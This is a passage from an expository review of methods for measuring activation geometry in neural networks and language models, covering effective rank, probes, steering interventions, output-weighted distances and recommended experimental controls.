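| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

Removing the top 10 directions hardly changed the accuracy, while keeping only those 10 reduced it to below chance. Results were similar in three other models. But the second intervention removes far more, since OLMo-2-7B has more than 4,000 other directions. Repeating both tests with 10 random directions would show whether the top 10 affect accuracy differently from the rest.

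Li and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the full spectrum, and that this justifies measures that take all directions into account, such as effective rank. But the result is also evidence against using effective rank to measure function. In the previous section's example of 1,000 directions with a decay exponent of 1, the top 10 hold 39% of the variance, and removing them raises the effective rank from 180 to about 470. If real activations behave similarly, effective rank can more than double while accuracy stays the same.

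In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on tasks they designed, to study how the variance a feature explains can differ from the network's use of it. One network received lists of 32 zeros and ones and had to output the value of one entry (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four other entries was odd (the hard feature). It learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the top two principal components shows one cluster for each value of the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

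Both features still determine the output. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the layer's typical activations with and without it, and added a multiple of this difference to the layer's activations. This flipped the network's answer for that feature, and affected the other answer only when the change was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change than flipping the answer for the easy one.

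A direction can hold most of the variance in the activations without mattering more to the output. Suppose the activations are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the output depends only on the signs of the two coordinates, and equally on each. The first direction holds 90% of the variance, and switching its sign moves the activation by 6, compared with 2 for the second direction.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, because the gap in variance between the easy and hard features narrowed when the network learned the hard one first. A hard feature can also be built from several intermediate results, which spreads its variance over more directions. In other experiments, features common in the training data took up more variance, as did features a transformer had to output early in a sequence. The bias can disappear or reverse. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout,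 for example, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one.

The variance of the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. A model's spectrum can therefore become more uneven while the model is learning something that hardly appears in the spectrum. This is another reason not to assume that the directions that grow during consolidation are responsible for new abilities.

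### Equal functions with different geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks with two linear layers, where a matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden activation and W₂ turns that into the output:

y = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so the output stays the same for every input, but the hidden activations are different.

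Suppose four inputs have the hidden activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which have an effective rank of 2. If we multiply the first entry by 10 and make the next layer divide it by 10, the two directions' shares of the variance become 0.99 and 0.01. The effective rank falls to 1.06, although the network still computes the same function.

Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. They did something similar in a non-linear network that recognises handwritten digits, and its predicted class stayed the same for every training example.

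Some of these solutions are more robust to noise in the weights than others. Noise in W₂ does more damage when the hidden activations have large norms, and noise in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions least affected by weight noise all have the same dot products between hidden activations, and therefore the same matrix entropy. Keeping the weights as small as possible, which weight decay encourages, also fixes the dot products, though generally at different values. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data don't fix the dot products. Training can therefore tie the geometry to the task, but the spectrum also depends on what else the training favors, such as small weights or robustness to weight noise.

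Transformers leave much less of this freedom in the residual stream, because each block normalises its input. Suppose we multiply the first entry of every activation by 10, and divide it by 10 again after the normalisation. The result for (0, 5) is the same as without the rescaling, but the result for (3, 4) is only about a sixth as long, because the normalisation divided by the stretched length. The error differs between tokens, so no fixed matrix can correct it.

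Rotating the residual stream or multiplying all of it by a constant are the main changes that the architecture allows without altering the model's output. Later weights can undo a rotation because it doesn't change any lengths, and normalisation cancels the constant. Neither change affects matrix entropy or intrinsic dimension. Matrix entropy stays the same because a rotation preserves the singular values and a constant multiplies them all equally, and intrinsic dimension depends only on ratios of distances. A rotation can, however, change how much of an activation's length lies in its few largest coordinates.

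*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns this into a general test. If we can change the weights so that a measured quantity changes but the model's function does not, the quantity is a property of those particular weights and not of the function.

A measure can pass the test in one part of a model and fail it in another. An attention head uses only the dot products of queries and keys, so we can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix and adjust the keys to leave those products unchanged. The angles between keys and the keys' effective rank therefore fail the test, unless the model also normalises the keys. Yao and colleagues show that rotary position encoding, which many models use, limits the choice of matrix but doesn't eliminate it. The learned constants that follow a normalisation raise the same problem, because we can change them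 and compensate in the next matrix. A spectrum measured after those constants are applied is therefore less meaningful than one measured in the residual stream.

Linear readability may be tied more closely to the function a model computes than the spectrum is. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all or none of the models with identical output distributions.

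Even a measure that passes the test may reveal little about the computation. The test covers only changes that preserve the function exactly, but models with slightly different functions can make the same decisions with very different spectra. This happened with the small transformers in the previous section, which made the same decisions after researchers shrank some of their directions tenfold and adjusted the readout, even though their spectra were very different.

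### Properties that a probe can read

A probe tests for a particular property, so it supports a more specific claim than a spectrum does. But different prompts almost never produce the same activation, so nearly any property of a prompt can in principle be recovered from its activation, whether or not the model uses that property.

Even when a probe can easily read a feature, the network may not have learned to compute it or use it. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, a linear probe could read the easy feature from the layer before the output with at least 98% accuracy before the network was trained, because the random weights had passed the input along. Braun and colleagues inserted neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These neurons change the layer's geometry, and a probe can read whatever they respond to, but they can't affect the output.

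Conversely, a failed probe doesn't prove that a property is absent. *Representation biases* discusses the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it first. Each step produces a new encrypted result, so the system carries out an orderly computation even though no simple probe could read its intermediate values. Such encryption is generally too slow for practical use, and there is probably no reason for language models to develop anything like it.

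Like Barez and colleagues, Lampinen and colleagues therefore require a causal test as well as a reliable readout. Researchers can erase a direction from the activation, add a vector to it, or replace it with one from another text. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding vectors often works in practice, but that researchers have to justify each method by its results.

These interventions can go wrong when researchers assume that a probe's direction is also the direction in which the property moves the activation. Suppose a property adds 1 to both entries of an activation when present and subtracts 1 from both when absent, while unrelated variation adds a large random number to the second entry. The best linear probe uses almost only the first entry, so its direction is close to (1, 0), but the property moves the activation along (1, 1). Adding a multiple of (1, 0)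 changes the probe's output but reproduces only half of the property's effect, because the second entry stays the same. Erasing (1, 0) also leaves the property's effect on the second entry in place.

Yao and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Probe weights and steering vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates, so converting one into the other requires a choice of how to measure lengths and angles. They also discuss an influential study of how models refuse requests, in which researchers estimated one vector and tested both adding it to the activations and removing its direction from them. The effect of adding the vector depends on its length, but the effect of removing its direction does not, so the two results don't support exactly the same claim.

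The way researchers choose which directions to test can also bias the result. If they use principal component analysis, they will mostly test features with high variance. Each successful intervention confirms that one feature matters, but researchers may never test low-variance features like the hard one in Lampinen and colleagues' network.

An intervention can also be too strong. Suppose two features each add between −1 and 1 to a logit, and the answer depends on the sign of the sum. If we add 100 to the first feature, that feature always determines the answer and could look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues call this problem causal preemption. It is less likely when changes stay within the range that occurs in ordinary text.

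### Effects of the set-up

A measure can also mostly reflect the length of the text or the choice of model. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026) tested eight measures for these effects, including effective rank, the share of the top direction and four estimators of intrinsic dimension. Eight models generated texts, mostly scientific abstracts, and six models read them. For each text, the researchers averaged each measure over all layers of the model that read it.

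Two of the measures, the Schatten norm and MOM, had rank correlations above 0.7 with the length of the generated text. The Schatten norm measures the overall size of the singular values, and its correlation with length is largely arithmetic, because every additional token adds to the total squared magnitude of the activations. MOM is an estimator of intrinsic dimension. When Yusupov and colleagues removed the linear effect of text length, both measures lost most of their ability to distinguish the models that had written the texts. By contrast, the identity of the writing model explained 18% of the variance in effective rank before the correction and 16% after.

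On human-written text, 88 to 97% of the variance in the measures came from which model processed the text. Yusupov and colleagues conclude that the measures reflect an interaction between the text and the model. Their calculation supports the narrower conclusion that raw values are not comparable across models, because these percentages describe differences between the models' averages. A measure could be higher in one model than in another for every text and still rank the texts in the same order in both, so it might still work well within one model.

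Agreement on rankings is a better test, and the results were mixed. For abstracts that models had written from titles alone, Yusupov and colleagues compared how three larger reading models ranked the writers. Each reading model's average rank correlation with the others ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 for MOM, but only from 0.20 to 0.30 for the Schatten norm.

They also tested whether geometry adds anything to simpler descriptions of a text. They used a classifier to identify which of six models had written an abstract. With ordinary text statistics, such as word count, variety of vocabulary and how improbable the text is under GPT-2, it was right 69% of the time. Adding all eight geometric measures raised this to 78%, but a richer set of text statistics, including the frequencies of individual words, might achieve the same.

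In a separate test, the geometric measures distinguished human from generated text better than text statistics did with two of the six reading models, and worse with the other four. After correcting for length, Yusupov and colleagues found little relation between the geometric measures and standard measures of text quality. The clearest correlation, about 0.54, was between variety of vocabulary and two estimators of intrinsic dimension.

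Geometry can still be useful for prediction without explaining anything, much as doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before they understood the mechanism. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) make this case for image classifiers in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They measured the cloud of activations for each class of image. Networks with lower-dimensional clouds tended to do worse on new classes, even when their accuracy on the original classes was nearly the same.

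Chou and colleagues then applied this finding to 20 published architectures, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were more accurate on the original classes. But where the older weights scored higher on dimension and a related measure, they did better on new data.

This use of geometry skips the second step of the argument, but the prediction has to hold up against simpler explanations. Kulkarni and colleagues found that effective rank added little to a prediction of language model loss once they accounted for the training settings. The measure Chou and colleagues used may do better partly because it gives more weight to points that matter for separating the classes.

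### Measuring distance by its effect on the output

For a language model, we can similarly weight each direction by how much it affects the prediction. This is easiest at the last layer. Suppose the normalised final activation changes by a small vector δ. The logit of each token y changes by w_y · δ, where w_y is the token's row in the unembedding matrix W. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is then about half the variance of these logit changes, weighted by the model's probabilities p:

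KL ≈ ½ Var_p(w_y · δ) = ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the covariance matrix of the rows of W, weighted by p. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and δ raises one of their logits by 0.2, the variance is 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.005 nats. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the same change gives a divergence of about 0.0002 nats. A change that raises all logits equally has a variance of zero, which is correct because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

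*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) studies this geometry at the last layer and leaves earlier layers to future research. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend it to those layers with a matrix J, which converts a small change in an earlier activation into the resulting change in the final one. The divergence becomes

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

*Prompt Geometry* (2026) cites measurements of this kind in GPT-2, where the effective dimension was only a few percent of the available space. In GPT-2 Small, 3% would be 23 of 768 directions. The effective dimension here is the number of directions that affect the prediction, whereas the effective rank of a cloud of activations is the number of directions in which they vary. These can be completely different directions.

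Wang and colleagues used G to steer the form of verbs, for example from "run" to "runs", while changing the rest of the prediction as little as possible. When they used ordinary distance to produce the same shift in verb form, it disturbed the other tokens more, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median factors were 1.8 and 2.5. This is good evidence that G captures something that ordinary distance misses. However, the method minimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures, so it should have some advantage.

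*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) applies the same construction to all tokens at once. Summing each token's sensitivities gives an estimate of which tokens matter most to the prediction.

A simpler approach uses only W. The logits are dot products of activations with the rows of W, so they stay the same if we transform the rows with an invertible matrix and the activations with its inverse transpose. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the causal inner product, which uses this freedom to place tokens and activations in a shared space. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, the causal inner product also connects probing with steering, the conversion that went wrong in the two-entry example. Unlike H, this inner product is the same in every context, so it can't reflect how certain the model is. A distance based on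 W alone would also miss the effect of entropy neurons, which write into directions that W maps almost to zero and act through the normalisation. G can include this effect because J can include the normalisation.

Researchers could also recalculate matrix entropy with such a distance, to count only directions that both vary and affect the prediction. This isn't straightforward, because G differs between activations and they would have to average it over the cloud. A distance based on the next token alone would also ignore differences that matter only for later text, like those in Shai and colleagues' experiments, so it would help to include effects on later predictions.

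Another limitation is that G describes only small changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at larger ones. They took the activations A and B of the last tokens of two prompts after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replacing A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final activation moved. With dissimilar prompts, it hardly moved at first, then jumped, and then hardly moved again. With two prompts that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate.

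Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which an activation can move without much effect on the output. G would be close to zero inside such a region, even if a slightly larger step would change the prediction completely. Stable regions are also a problem for intrinsic dimension, because variation within a region can raise the estimate while making little difference to the next token.

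The jumps became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models. In randomly initialised models, the movement was almost constant. These models normalise their activations too, so normalisation can't be the main cause of the jumps. It could produce a mild version of the effect by itself, because if A and B have equal lengths and are at right angles, the direction of the mixture turns twice as fast halfway between them as at either end. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

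### Claims and controls

Four simple controls can catch many of these errors. An untrained copy of the model shows how much of the geometry comes from the architecture and the input. Shuffled text keeps the same words but removes most of the meaning, although the expected result depends on which cloud of activations is measured. Texts of matched length rule out length effects like those in Yusupov and colleagues' study. Removing the first token usually eliminates the largest activation, but some models have other very large activations. Stronger claims also require interventions.

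| Claim | Evidence needed | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The activations lie mostly along a few directions | the spectrum, with a full description of the cloud | first token removed; activations rescaled to equal length; matched text length |
| The activations have a low intrinsic dimension | similar estimates over a range of scales | artificial clouds of known dimension; the same number of points and similar neighbours |
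| The geometry results from learning | a consistent change over training, in several runs | untrained model |
| The geometry reflects the structure of the text | a difference between ordinary and altered text | shuffled text; matched length; several reading models |
| A layer makes a property easy to read | accuracy or code length of a probe on new data | untrained model; random labels |
| The model uses the property | interventions that change the output as predicted | equally large changes in random directions; changes within the normal range |
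| A high or low value helps the model | better performance after changing the value directly, with the same training data | an equally strong change to an unrelated property |
| The measure predicts performance | correct predictions for models not used to find the relation | model size; training settings; simpler measures |
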